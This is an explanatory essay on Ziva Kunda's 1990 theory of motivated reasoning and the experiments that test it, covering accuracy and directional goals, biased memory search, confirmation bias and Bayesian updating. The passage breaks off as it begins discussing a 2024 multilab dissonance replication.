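# Ziva Kunda's "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" and how rationalist writers use the idea

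## The dispute Kunda entered and her two kinds of goal

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish about its outcome. The standard reference for the idea is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), an article in Psychological Bulletin by the Israeli social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1955–2004). Kunda received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1985, was teaching at Princeton when the article appeared, and moved to the University of Waterloo in Ontario in 1992. The article reviews several decades of experiments, some of them her own, and proposes a theory to explain them. Many people outside psychology first meet the term through the Sequences, the essays on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly from 2006 to 2009. One of the main faults those essays warn against is arguing oneself into a welcome belief, which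 psychologists call motivated reasoning, though Kunda used the term more broadly.

### The quarrel over wishful belief

Early social psychologists assumed that people can believe something because they want to. Much of their evidence came from research on cognitive dissonance. In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and that they relieve it by changing a belief. In a well-known 1959 experiment, people rated a boring task more favourably after agreeing to describe it as enjoyable.

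In the 1970s this view came under heavy attack. Dale Miller and Michael Ross in 1975, and Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in 1980, argued that every finding offered as proof of wishful belief could be explained just as well by what people already believed. For example, a woman with years of good results who fails a test has grounds to call it a bad test, even if she doesn't care about the outcome, though she may also want to think well of herself. Daryl Bem treated dissonance in a similar way, suggesting that people have limited access to their own attitudes and infer them from what they have just done. The critics also argued that psychologists already needed memory, expectation and inference to explain other things, so if these explained the self-serving findings too, there was no reason to add wishes.

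Some theorists concluded that no experiment could settle the dispute. Kunda thought it had lasted because researchers had neglected how wanting to believe something leads to believing it. In her account, a wish works through the same processes the critics had invoked, by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses to consider a question. If she is right, signs of ordinary inference do not count against a motive, but they do not establish one either. Researchers still argue over how to distinguish the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief.

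### Two goals

Kunda used "motivation" to mean "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished two kinds of goal, a distinction she credited to the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion.

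A couple selling their house may have both kinds of goal. They need to know what it will sell for, because too high an asking price leaves the house unsold and too low a price costs them money. Any figure would satisfy this goal if it were accurate. They also hope the figure is high, because they want to buy a larger house, and only a high figure would satisfy that hope.

In Kunda's theory, both goals affect which beliefs and strategies people apply to a problem. People who want to be accurate tend to use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer tend to use the ones most likely to produce it.

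### What the wish to be accurate does

Experimenters study accuracy goals alone by making mistakes more consequential without making any one answer more attractive, then checking whether a familiar bias shrinks. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) studied 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. Participants who expected to be evaluated or to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and the first number they had seen. Time pressure strengthened these biases.

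Several of Kunda's main examples come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied accountability by telling participants that they would have to justify their views to someone else. In 1983 Tetlock had people judge guilt in a simulated murder trial. Such judgments tend to show a primacy effect, in which early evidence counts for more than late evidence. Participants who expected to justify their views showed less of this effect, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Telling them after the evidence but before they gave their judgment made no difference. If accountability only made people guarded about what they said, the late warning should have worked too, so it seems to change how people take the evidence in.

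An experiment that Tetlock published in 1985 counts against another possibility, that accountable people retreat to moderate answers, which can look like less bias. It tested the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain an action by the actor's character even when the actor had little choice. Accountable participants drew weaker conclusions about character when the actor had little choice, but not when the actor had plenty.

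Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, measured accuracy directly. Participants saw how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and predicted their answers to 16 more. One group answered anonymously, one learned before seeing the first set of answers that they would have to justify their responses, and one learned this only after seeing them. The group told beforehand formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately, and had confidence that better matched their accuracy. The group told later had none of these advantages.

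Not everyone has found the same benefit. Ruscio, in *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, tested 112 people and found that accountability improved their confidence ratings under some task conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. This requirement changed neither the accuracy of the judgments nor how people made them.

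Kunda expected such failures. For an accuracy goal to reduce a bias, she wrote, people must have a better way of reasoning, regard it as better, and be able to call it up at will. Someone who has never learned that small samples mislead will not start allowing for it because the stakes are higher. She thought this explained why incentives and warnings had failed to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Research on payment is consistent with this. *Reducing cheap talk?* describes Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's review of 74 studies, in which they concluded that pay helps only where it increases effort and effort helps with the task. In a handful of the studies, pay made performance worse.

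Accountability can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens a prediction based on relevant information. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student named Robert. Some participants learned only how many hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned details such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. Participants knew that the average was 3.0 and that they should give this figure if they felt they had no useful information.

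Tetlock and Boettger measured how far the predictions departed from 3.0. The irrelevant details cut the average departure from 0.58 to 0.32 among people who were not accountable, and from 0.62 to 0.11 among those who were. Robert's study hours, though very informative, then had almost no influence on the accountable group's predictions. Caution cannot explain this, since accountable people made slightly bolder predictions than the others when they had only the study hours, and bolder ones again when they received further relevant evidence. Their written thoughts suggest that they read meaning into the irrelevant details. One participant took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades; another took his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability. The groups were small, but a second task, on the likelihood that a therapy patient was a child abuser, gave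 the same pattern.

### When both goals are present

In most of these experiments, nobody had a reason to prefer one answer. The house sellers do, and so do most people with something at stake. Kunda suspected that a strong wish to be accurate might often increase the influence of such a preference, although the common assumption in 1990 was that it would reduce it. Accuracy goals make people think longer and harder, and a person who also wants a particular answer can use the extra thought to build a case for it. The sellers who stand to lose most from a wrong price may search hardest for neighbouring sales that justify a high one. Kunda offered this as an intuition and said that nobody had yet made a serious attempt to test it.

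In a 1976 experiment by Ellen Berscheid and colleagues, participants watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better. Close attention and bias can evidently go together, but the extra liking did not depend on the attention, so the experiment does not show that the attention caused the bias.

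Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) report a more suggestive experiment, with 325 participants, in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. Participants wrote down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment, either before or after committing themselves to a position. When they were accountable to an audience whose views they didn't know, they weighed several sides if they had not yet taken a stand, but put most of their effort into defending their position if they had. This resembles what Kunda had in mind, but accountability after a public commitment also arouses a wish to look consistent, which is different from a wish to be right.

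Paying people for correct answers avoids some of that difficulty, since it needs no audience. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 political headlines, eight true and eight false. Half of each set was more believable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. In the first experiment, participants without this bonus accepted on average 1.91 more headlines that suited their party than ones that did not. The bonus reduced this gap by 31%, to 1.31. Nearly all the change came from true headlines that suited the other party, which participants accepted 38% of the time without the bonus and 52% with it. Across the four experiments, pay had no significant effect on belief in false headlines.

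Paid participants may have merely guessed what fact-checkers would say. To test this, Rathje and colleagues gave one group a short text on the value of accuracy and promised them feedback instead of money. Acceptance of true headlines from the other side rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% with pay, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The text did not significantly reduce the overall partisan gap, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a change.

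In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) suspected that headlines already in circulation make the task too easy, because people often know the right answer and withhold it out of loyalty. They took 20 little-known findings from academic journals, reversed half of them, and showed them to 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans over three studies. A bonus or penalty of ten cents per answer reduced partisan bias by about a third. Raising the stakes to $1.50 did no better, reducing bias by 22%, and the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each. In the third study, bias persisted even when participants could rate a statement false at no risk to their earnings. Stein and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement is sincere.

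The two teams' figures are closer than their papers' titles suggest. In both sets of experiments, paying participants reduced the partisan gap by roughly a quarter to a third. Rathje and colleagues emphasise this reduction, while Stein and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained. It is unclear how much of the reduction reflects better reasoning rather than franker answers, though paid participants in the headline experiments spent slightly longer on each item, which suggests some extra effort. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) extends the research to visual misinformation and reports that incentives improve people's ability to recognise it and their efforts to verify it.

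These results are mildly discouraging for Kunda's conjecture. If accuracy goals often strengthened the pull of a desired conclusion, paying people for accuracy should have widened the partisan gap, but on average it narrowed the gap. Rathje and colleagues also paid some participants to pick out headlines that their own party would like. This lowered scores for telling true headlines from false ones, but pay for accuracy raised those scores whether or not the partisan bonus was also offered. Still, predicting what one's party will like differs from wanting a headline to be true. Judging a headline quickly also leaves little time to build a case at length, as Kunda described, so her conjecture may still hold for questions that people work on for days.

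### How the term narrowed

Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that researchers now usually reserve the term for cases in which a directional goal is strong and outweighs the wish to be accurate, and they do the same. Some writers still use Kunda's wider sense. For example, *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, on attitudes to legal precedent, lists accuracy motivation as one of two forms of motivated reasoning.

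Psychologists also disagree about how the goals relate. Hutmacher and colleagues treat them as separate, so that a person can hold both strongly, while others see them as opposite ends of one scale. Martel (2024) writes in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that many scholars see partisan motives as fundamentally in tension with the search for truth, and cites Kunda's article as an example. Kunda's conjecture fits that description poorly. The house sellers engage in motivated reasoning in the narrow sense only if their hope outweighs their need for a realistic price. In Kunda's sense they do so either way, and the need for a realistic price may itself make them look harder for reasons to ask for more.

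## How a wish shapes a conclusion, and what limits it

In Kunda's theory, people who want to believe something must first build a case for it. A couple selling their house, for example, would like a high valuation. They search their memories for anything that bears on the price, and tend to recall points that support a high one, such as the neighbour who sold within a week or the rule that a new kitchen adds value. They may combine these into a new belief, perhaps that families leaving the city will pay extra for a garden like theirs. They accept the high figure if they think their case would persuade a dispassionate observer, but give it up if every comparable house they can think of sold for less.

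A wish to reach a particular conclusion makes supporting memories, beliefs and rules of inference easier to retrieve, which affects how people search their memory and build new beliefs. Kunda describes this as a biased memory search. People also need a presentable case for the conclusion, which limits what they can believe. One can call this limit the justification constraint. Kunda wrote that people believe what they want to "only to the extent that reason permits".

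The couple will probably feel they have been fair, because they consulted evidence and dropped the claims they could not support. Kunda calls this feeling the "illusion of objectivity", a term she took from the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg. The couple do not notice that they have used only part of what they know. If they were buying the same house, they might remember the damp cellar and argue just as sincerely for a low price. Their imagined observer hears only the evidence they have retrieved, so this check can expose a weak argument without revealing the arguments they left out.

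Kunda also considered what sets off the search. In dissonance experiments, people who took a tranquilliser did not change their attitudes to fit their behaviour, and people who blamed their agitation on something else changed them less. She suggested that people take agitation as a cue that something worries them, then look for a way the worry could be unfounded. Someone who has just learned of a deadly disease needs no such cue. Kunda thought other cues might have the same effect, but the one experiment that had tested this gave mixed results.

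### Searching memory

The main evidence for a biased search comes from Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990). They led some students to believe that introversion helps people succeed and others that extraversion does, then asked them for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. Students led to believe that introversion was desirable were more likely to list an introverted memory first, and they listed more introverted memories overall. In another experiment, students led to believe the same thing were quicker to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones.

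Reading about introversion might remind people of quiet evenings whether or not they want to be introverts. The 1990 paper included a check on this, which Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues describe in *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*. Some students read that the trait helped people succeed as police officers, a career of little interest to them. They rated the trait as desirable but did not come to see themselves as having more of it.

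Kunda considered two other explanations. Students might list flattering memories to impress the experimenter, but that would not easily explain the differences in how fast they responded, because speed is harder to control. Emotion might slow some responses, but that would not explain why people recalled more memories of one kind. She also noted that these experiments typically asked for memories before asking people what they now believed about themselves, so the memories were less likely to be excuses for an opinion already given.

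Markus and Kunda (1986) tested a different wish by making people feel either extremely unusual or extremely ordinary, both of which are unpleasant. People were then relatively faster to accept adjectives describing the opposite quality. A 1981 study by Ross, McFarland and Fletcher is harder to interpret. People led to think toothbrushing was unhealthy reported having brushed less often recently than people who heard it was healthy. They may have searched their memories selectively, or they may have inferred how often they had brushed from their new opinion of brushing.

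Kaufmann and colleagues ran a modified version of the introversion experiment with 127 Australian psychology students. Each student read a 98-word summary of an invented study that linked one of the two traits to success. Among students whose summary favoured introversion, an average of 39% of the memories they reported were introverted, compared with 24% among the others. The difference was statistically significant and moderate in size, at half a standard deviation. The students' ratings of their own personalities differed less, at 5.3 and 4.7 on a ten-point scale where higher scores meant more introverted, and this difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = .07).

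This supports the finding about memory, but it is weaker evidence for Kunda's sequence because the students rated themselves before they recalled anything, so they could have chosen memories to back up the rating. No group read a neutral text, so it is also impossible to tell whether praise of introversion brought out introverted memories, praise of extraversion suppressed them, or both.

Other work suggests that the wish affects what kind of memories people recall, as well as how many. Brunot and Sanitioso (2004), in *Motivational influence on the quality of memories*, found that people recalled more general memories of the trait they had been led to value. A general memory, such as usually staying quiet at parties, supports a claim about one's character better than a memory of one quiet party does.

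### Where the case runs out

Wanting to have a trait can change how people see themselves, but only within limits. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested this with students who were already extraverts or introverts. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted after reading that extraversion brings success than after reading that introversion does. But whichever text they read, the extraverts still rated themselves considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

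Kunda found the same pattern in older dissonance research. In the 1959 experiment with the boring task, people told someone else that it had been "a lot of fun" and "exciting", then rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5. People who had not been induced to say this rated it about −0.45. The first group's rating was higher, but still far below their own description. In a 1967 experiment, people who had endorsed a law restricting free speech opposed it less than others did, but they still opposed it.

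Klein and Kunda (1989) found that people also build beliefs to support the conclusion they want. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, then saw a sample of his answers, all correct. Future partners had reason to hope he was good, while future opponents had reason to hope he was not. The opponents rated him lower than the partners did, but still better than average. They also thought, more than the partners did, that the average student was good at the game and that luck mattered. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, and being someone's opponent reveals nothing about his knowledge of history, so participants' prior beliefs cannot easily explain the difference.

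Vague terms leave more room for this kind of construction. Most people consider themselves above average on many traits, and Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found this tendency stronger for traits that can mean several things. People can all call themselves unusually sensitive if they each define sensitivity by what they do well. The tendency shrank when the experimenters supplied a specific definition.

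Omoto and Borgida (1988) reported a case in which people seem to have had too little information to reach the conclusion they wanted. White men who expected to date a white woman paid more attention to information about her than men who expected only a brief meeting, but they did not like her any better. Participants in the earlier dating experiment by Berscheid and colleagues had watched their prospective date in a taped discussion, whereas Omoto and Borgida's participants learned only about preferences such as foods and colours. Kunda's explanation is that such facts cannot justify concluding that someone is charming. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing two separate experiments, which differed in other ways too. A direct test would vary the amount of information within one experiment.

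Thomas Gilovich found a similar pattern among sports fans in 1983. Fans of a losing team lost some faith in its talent, but recovered it when reminded of a fluke that might have decided the game. Fans of the winning team hardly reacted to the fluke. Here, though, the two groups may have started with different beliefs about the teams.

Kunda acknowledged that these limits are only indirect evidence that people search their memory for reasons. A person who moves part of the way towards a new attitude may have run out of reasons for it, or may want to keep the old attitude as well.

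Games of chance are hard to explain with Kunda's theory, because people can't build a case for the outcome of a random draw. In a 1951 experiment, children were more likely to predict that they would draw a picture card when pictures won them a point than when pictures lost them one, although they knew how many pictures the pack held. Kunda suggested that a wish may change what people take a probability to mean, so that the same 60% seems only slightly likely to one person and fairly likely to another. On this account, wishes are still constrained by the facts, since the children's guesses followed the proportion of pictures in the pack. But the account doesn't explain a 1966 study by Irwin and Snodgrass, in which people estimated the odds from a series of observations. They gave higher estimates for desirable events, and also for events that were less frequent. Kunda thought the wish might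 have interfered with how they detected frequencies, but had no direct evidence for this.

Later researchers have proposed other limits. Hutmacher and colleagues cite evidence of a tipping point, at which people have seen so much contrary evidence that they feel they must change their minds. They also discuss Christopher Carpenter's argument that people avoid beliefs that would cause them trouble in daily life. Someone may find plenty of reasons to think he is a gifted athlete, but there is little point in believing it if the next race will prove him wrong. Carpenter's limit depends on the practical consequences of holding the belief rather than on whether the person can defend it, as Kunda's does.

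### The lawyer and the taxicab

Kunda argues that people search for rules of inference, among other things, and that a wish can sometimes lead them to a good rule. Her example is a puzzle that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in the early 1970s, given here with the figures in Northern Kentucky University's *Judgment Heuristics and Biases*. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

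Most people in Tversky and Kahneman's study put the chance above 50%, and some put it above 80%. As Futility Closet's *The Taxicab Problem* (2019) works it out, the answer is about 41%. The witness could report a Blue cab in two ways:

- The cab is Blue and the witness is right: 15% × 80% = 12%.
- The cab is Green and the witness is wrong: 85% × 20% = 17%.

In 100 cases, the witness will therefore say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, or about 41% of the time. There are so many Green cabs that mistakes about them outnumber correct sightings of Blue ones. The 15% is called the base rate, and people who answer 80% have ignored it. Some statisticians would dispute that 41% is the only defensible answer. A company's share of the city's cabs, for instance, need not equal its share of the accidents. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank note that competing schools of statistics have long given different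 answers to the same real-world problems.

Ginossar and Trope (1987) gave people a version of this problem and asked some of them to answer as the lawyer for the company whose cab the witness had named. Most people ignore the base rate, but the partisan goal led the "lawyers" to use it, as a statistics teacher would recommend. When the company had few cabs, they gave considerably lower estimates that one of its cabs was responsible.

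Kunda read this as a sign that the lawyers had searched for a rule that would help their client, but she added that the role may simply have made them think harder, which led them to a rule that happened to help. To tell these explanations apart, one must know what lawyers do when the rule hurts their client. Suppose the accused company ran 85% of the cabs instead of 15%. The same arithmetic would put the chance of its guilt at about 96%, so its lawyer would do better to ignore the base rate and stay with the witness's 80%. A lawyer who thinks harder but fairly would answer 96%, and one who looks only for helpful rules would answer 80%. Both answers are much higher than 41%, so a difference in estimates between low and high base rates does not settle which explanation is right. Kunda wrote that the study's design and results could not show whether all the lawyers had used the base rate or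 only those it helped. Playing a lawyer also differs from wanting something to be true, since people can argue for a client without believing the client is innocent.

Sanitioso and Kunda asked people to decide how many sports competitions they would watch before predicting the athletes' final ranking. Only those who expected watching to be hard work applied the principle that several results predict better than one. The principle suited them because, if each extra competition makes a prediction much more accurate, they would need to watch only a few. But again, the prospect of effort may have made them think harder in general.

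Wanting to be a certain kind of person can also improve reasoning. In a 2011 study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, people led to believe that rationality brings success saw themselves as more rational. They also spent longer on problems, used base rates more and answered more accurately.

### More scrutiny for bad news

Kunda's worry about the taxicab study, that a wish might change how hard people think, became the basis of a rival account. Peter Ditto and David Lopez argued in 1992 that people accept welcome evidence quickly and examine unwelcome evidence at length. The sellers who receive a high valuation put the house on the market, while those who receive a low one ask for a second opinion. Sellers can therefore end up with a flattering price without searching for flattering facts, because they stop checking when they like the answer.

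Ditto and Lopez told participants that they were being tested for a deficiency in an enzyme called TAA. The enzyme did not exist, but participants believed the result was relevant to their risk of pancreatic disorders later in life, as Everyday Psych explains. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some had been told that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. Those who got bad news waited much longer before accepting the result, according to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

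In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from damning information, which they turned over one card at a time. They could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, but those who liked the student kept going.

These experiments record when people stop looking, which is easier to observe than a search of memory, but they give weaker evidence of why people stop. Kunda had already raised a doubt about two earlier studies with an invented enzyme deficiency, in which people who tested positive rated the test as less accurate. College students tend to assume they are healthier than average, so prior belief alone could explain their distrust of a bad result. It could also explain why some people kept watching the strip.

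Hutmacher and colleagues say that one account concerns the kind of thinking people do and the other the amount, and they see no reason both can't be right. A low valuation might make the sellers think longer, and they might spend the extra time looking for faults in it. But the accounts suggest different places to look for mistakes. Kunda's view suggests that even a long and careful argument for a welcome conclusion may be one-sided throughout, while Ditto and Lopez's suggests that people are more likely to go wrong by accepting a welcome claim without examining it.

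### How the memory claim has fared

Kunda called the case for her mechanism "by no means ironclad" and asked for more research. Later studies of memory have given it only modest support. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Alice Eagly and colleagues, which found that people better remember information that suits their preferences. The overall effect was small and varied considerably between studies. Vedejová and Čavojová's 2022 research also suggests that selective recall often plays no prominent role.

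Ditto and Lopez's account offers one explanation. People who examine unwelcome evidence closely are likely to remember it, and they may need to remember it to answer it. Kunda's review gives the example of a 1983 experiment by Wyer and Frey, in which people who had been told they did badly on an intelligence test read a report with arguments for and against such tests. They judged the tests less valid than successful participants did, yet remembered more of the arguments in the tests' favour. Someone who admires a politician might forget a scandal, or might remember it in detail along with reasons why it was not so bad.

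These findings weaken Kunda's theory less than they may seem to. People searching their whole past for signs of introversion have far more to choose from than people recalling a report they have just read, and the moderate effect that Kaufmann and colleagues found was in the first kind of task. People can also build a case without forgetting anything, by finding fault with the evidence against them. But if forgetting a fact and remembering it can both serve a wish, a memory test alone will rarely be enough to tell whether a wish had any influence. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore regard the way people evaluate evidence they are given as the clearest instance of motivated reasoning, and researchers have also studied it most.

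## Wanting something to be true and expecting it to be true

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, recall or favour evidence that fits a hypothesis or belief, whether or not one wants it to be true. It could produce many of the results that Kunda attributed to wishes, so a one-sided search for evidence is not enough to show motivated reasoning.

### A puzzle with nothing at stake

The best-known demonstration is a number puzzle, which Yudkowsky later used in the Sequences. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each one Wason told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

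The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. One student tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and concluded from these three successes that the rule was to add two. When Wason said this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two. When that was also wrong, she announced the same rule in different words, and she gave up after 45 minutes. Students who were right first time had tried eight sets on average, including many that broke the pattern they had in mind, while those who were wrong had tried fewer than four.

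The students no doubt wanted to solve the puzzle, but they had no reason to hope that the rule was about adding two. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) explain the mistake without assuming that people wish to protect their guesses. They argue that people generally use a positive test strategy, in which they test a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts that the property will be present. For someone who suspects that the numbers go up in twos, 6, 8, 10 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one.

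A positive test can show that a guess is wrong, because the answer might be no. In Wason's puzzle, though, the answer is always yes, since any numbers that go up in twos also go up. Only a set like 2, 4, 7, which breaks the guess but follows the rule, can expose the error. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have shown that "going up in twos" was too broad. Klayman and Ha therefore consider positive testing a good general method that fails under particular conditions, which Wason had deliberately created.

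They also describe a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues made the puzzle much easier by calling sets that followed the rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of saying yes or no. People used even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and looked for examples of each. They did better because they had a second hypothesis to test, without becoming any more willing to try to disprove the first.

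### What a wish might add

Kunda drew on this research to suggest how a wish could bias a search of memory. The wish may only lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true. Someone who would like to be an extravert asks "Am I extraverted?" and looks for cases that fit, as people do when they test most ideas. Nearly everyone can remember being sociable at some point, so the person is likely to answer yes.

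Two experiments Kunda cites show that a question alone can affect what people remember and how they judge themselves or others. In 1979 Snyder and Cantor had people read a detailed account of someone's behaviour. Several days later, they asked some of them whether this person would suit a job for an extravert, and others about a job for an introvert. Both groups reported more facts that fitted the job they were asked about, and judged the person more suitable for it than the other group did. In 1989 Sanitioso asked some people whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted. Those asked about extraversion recalled more extraverted things about themselves and rated themselves as more extraverted. These results resemble those of the experiments in which students read that one of the traits brings success, but here nobody had praised either trait.

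Kunda wrote that the strongest form of this account removes the motivational "engine" from motivated reasoning. What people want affects which question they ask, but has no influence on how they answer it. They would then go through the same steps and make the same kinds of mistake whether they were asking if a conclusion they want is true or if one they expect is true. A couple selling a house and a couple buying it would still start from different questions because they want different things, but how far each couple went wrong would depend on what they knew and which rules of inference they had available.

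Kunda left open whether wishes also affect reasoning in other ways. Someone who dislikes a study's conclusion might ask whether the method is faulty, then whether the researcher is incompetent, then whether the results are weak, stopping only when they find a reason to reject it. Wishes might also make people search harder for evidence that supports what they want to be true, or suppress evidence against it.

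Kunda also raised the opposite possibility, that expectations may involve a wish. People may find it unpleasant to give up a belief they have held for years, even if they don't otherwise care about the subject. In a 1989 experiment, she and B. R. Sherman found that readers examined an implausible claim, that caffeine might be good for them, about as critically as a threatening one. Perhaps threatening claims provoke the same scrutiny as any surprising claim, or perhaps people dislike being surprised. Kunda thought it was too early to say, and accepted that all the examples in her review could have resulted from the question alone.

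### Judging a study by its result

Kunda describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper that most clearly shows how hard it is to separate wishes from expectations. The researchers selected people who were for or against capital punishment and showed them two studies that used different methods. One concluded that capital punishment deterred crime and the other that it did not. Participants were more critical of the study that contradicted their view, objecting, for example, to a small sample or a failure to control for other variables. After reading both studies, the two sides were further apart than before.

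The experimenters supplied criticisms and counterarguments, so participants did not have to think of these objections. Before they saw the criticisms, people on both sides moved towards the conclusion of the single study they had read. Kunda took this as support for the justification constraint, since people accepted unwelcome evidence until they had a way to refute it. But she acknowledged that the study they criticised may simply have seemed less plausible to them, given what they already believed.

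A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that Ann and Ben have no preference about whether capital punishment deters crime. Ann puts the chance that it does at 80%, and Ben puts it at 20%. Both believe that half of all studies are sound and always give the right answer, while the other half are flawed and no more accurate than a coin toss. Then they both read a study that reports a deterrent effect.

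| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in deterrence before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that a study is sound and reports deterrence | 50% × 80% = 40% | 50% × 20% = 10% |
| Chance that a study is flawed and reports deterrence | 50% × 50% = 25% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Chance that this study is sound | 40 / 65 = 62% | 10 / 35 = 29% |
| Belief in deterrence after reading | 92% | 43% |

Ann thinks the study is probably sound and Ben thinks it is probably flawed, although they read the same study and neither wants a particular answer. Both have followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. If the study had found the opposite, their judgments would have been reversed.

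This explains why the two sides in the capital punishment experiment gave different ratings, but not why they moved apart. Ann and Ben both become more confident in deterrence after the first study, and a second study with the opposite result would take them back to exactly 80% and 20%. People who follow Bayes' rule can still move apart if they also disagree about other things, such as which research methods to trust, so polarisation does not prove that people's wishes influenced their beliefs either. Polarisation may also be less common than the experiment suggests. Hutmacher and colleagues cite several later studies in which people did respond to unwelcome evidence, though how much they did so depended on the circumstances.

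They also describe a dispute over whether Ann and Ben are reasoning well. Some researchers think it is rational to be more suspicious of a study that contradicts what one has good reason to believe. Others think people should judge a study's methods without regard to its result. Even on the more permissive view, how much suspicion a prior belief justifies depends on how the person formed it. If Ben has spent years reading only writers he agrees with, a wish may have shaped his 20% before he opened this study. An experiment that measures only how he reads the study would miss that influence.

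In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two ways of reducing the bias. Telling people to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but asking them how they would have judged the study if it had produced the opposite result eliminated the bias. Kunda concluded that people either do not notice that they favour evidence for their hypothesis or see nothing wrong with doing so. Similarly, in a 1980 experiment on general knowledge, people became less confident in their answers when asked for reasons they might be wrong. Asking for reasons they were right did not change their confidence, presumably because they had already thought of some.

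Considering the opposite may work much as the second name did in Wason's puzzle, by giving people another hypothesis to seek evidence for. This fits Kunda's suggestion about questions, but it does not show whether a wish or an expectation prompted the original question. The instruction's effect counts somewhat against the idea that participants were reasoning like Ann and Ben. Ben already knows he would have trusted the study more if it had found the opposite, and he thinks he would have been right to, so the instruction gives him no reason to change his rating. The participants seem to have seen their double standard as a mistake once they noticed it.

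### Kunda's replies to the objection

To separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief, an experimenter needs people who share the belief but differ in what they have to lose. Kunda tried to arrange this in 1987 by having men and women read an article about the health risks of caffeine for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had the most to lose if the article was right, found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference.

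The caffeine study is better evidence than the capital punishment experiment that wishes affect judgment, but only if men and women had the same relevant beliefs. The article was about caffeine's effect on women. A woman who has drunk coffee for years and feels well has some evidence that it does not seriously harm women like her, and a man who drinks as much has no such evidence. Kunda could not assign caffeine habits at random, so she could not rule out differences like this.

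Her other main reply was to Daryl Bem, who explained the dissonance experiments by saying that people merely infer their attitudes from their behaviour. If that were so, agitation should not affect the results, but experiments in which people took a tranquilliser, or blamed their agitation on something else, suggested that it did. Kunda thought this ruled out a purely cognitive explanation.

### The dissonance replication

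That confidence now looks premature. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a standard dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They based it on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had only ten people in each group and reported an extremely large effect.

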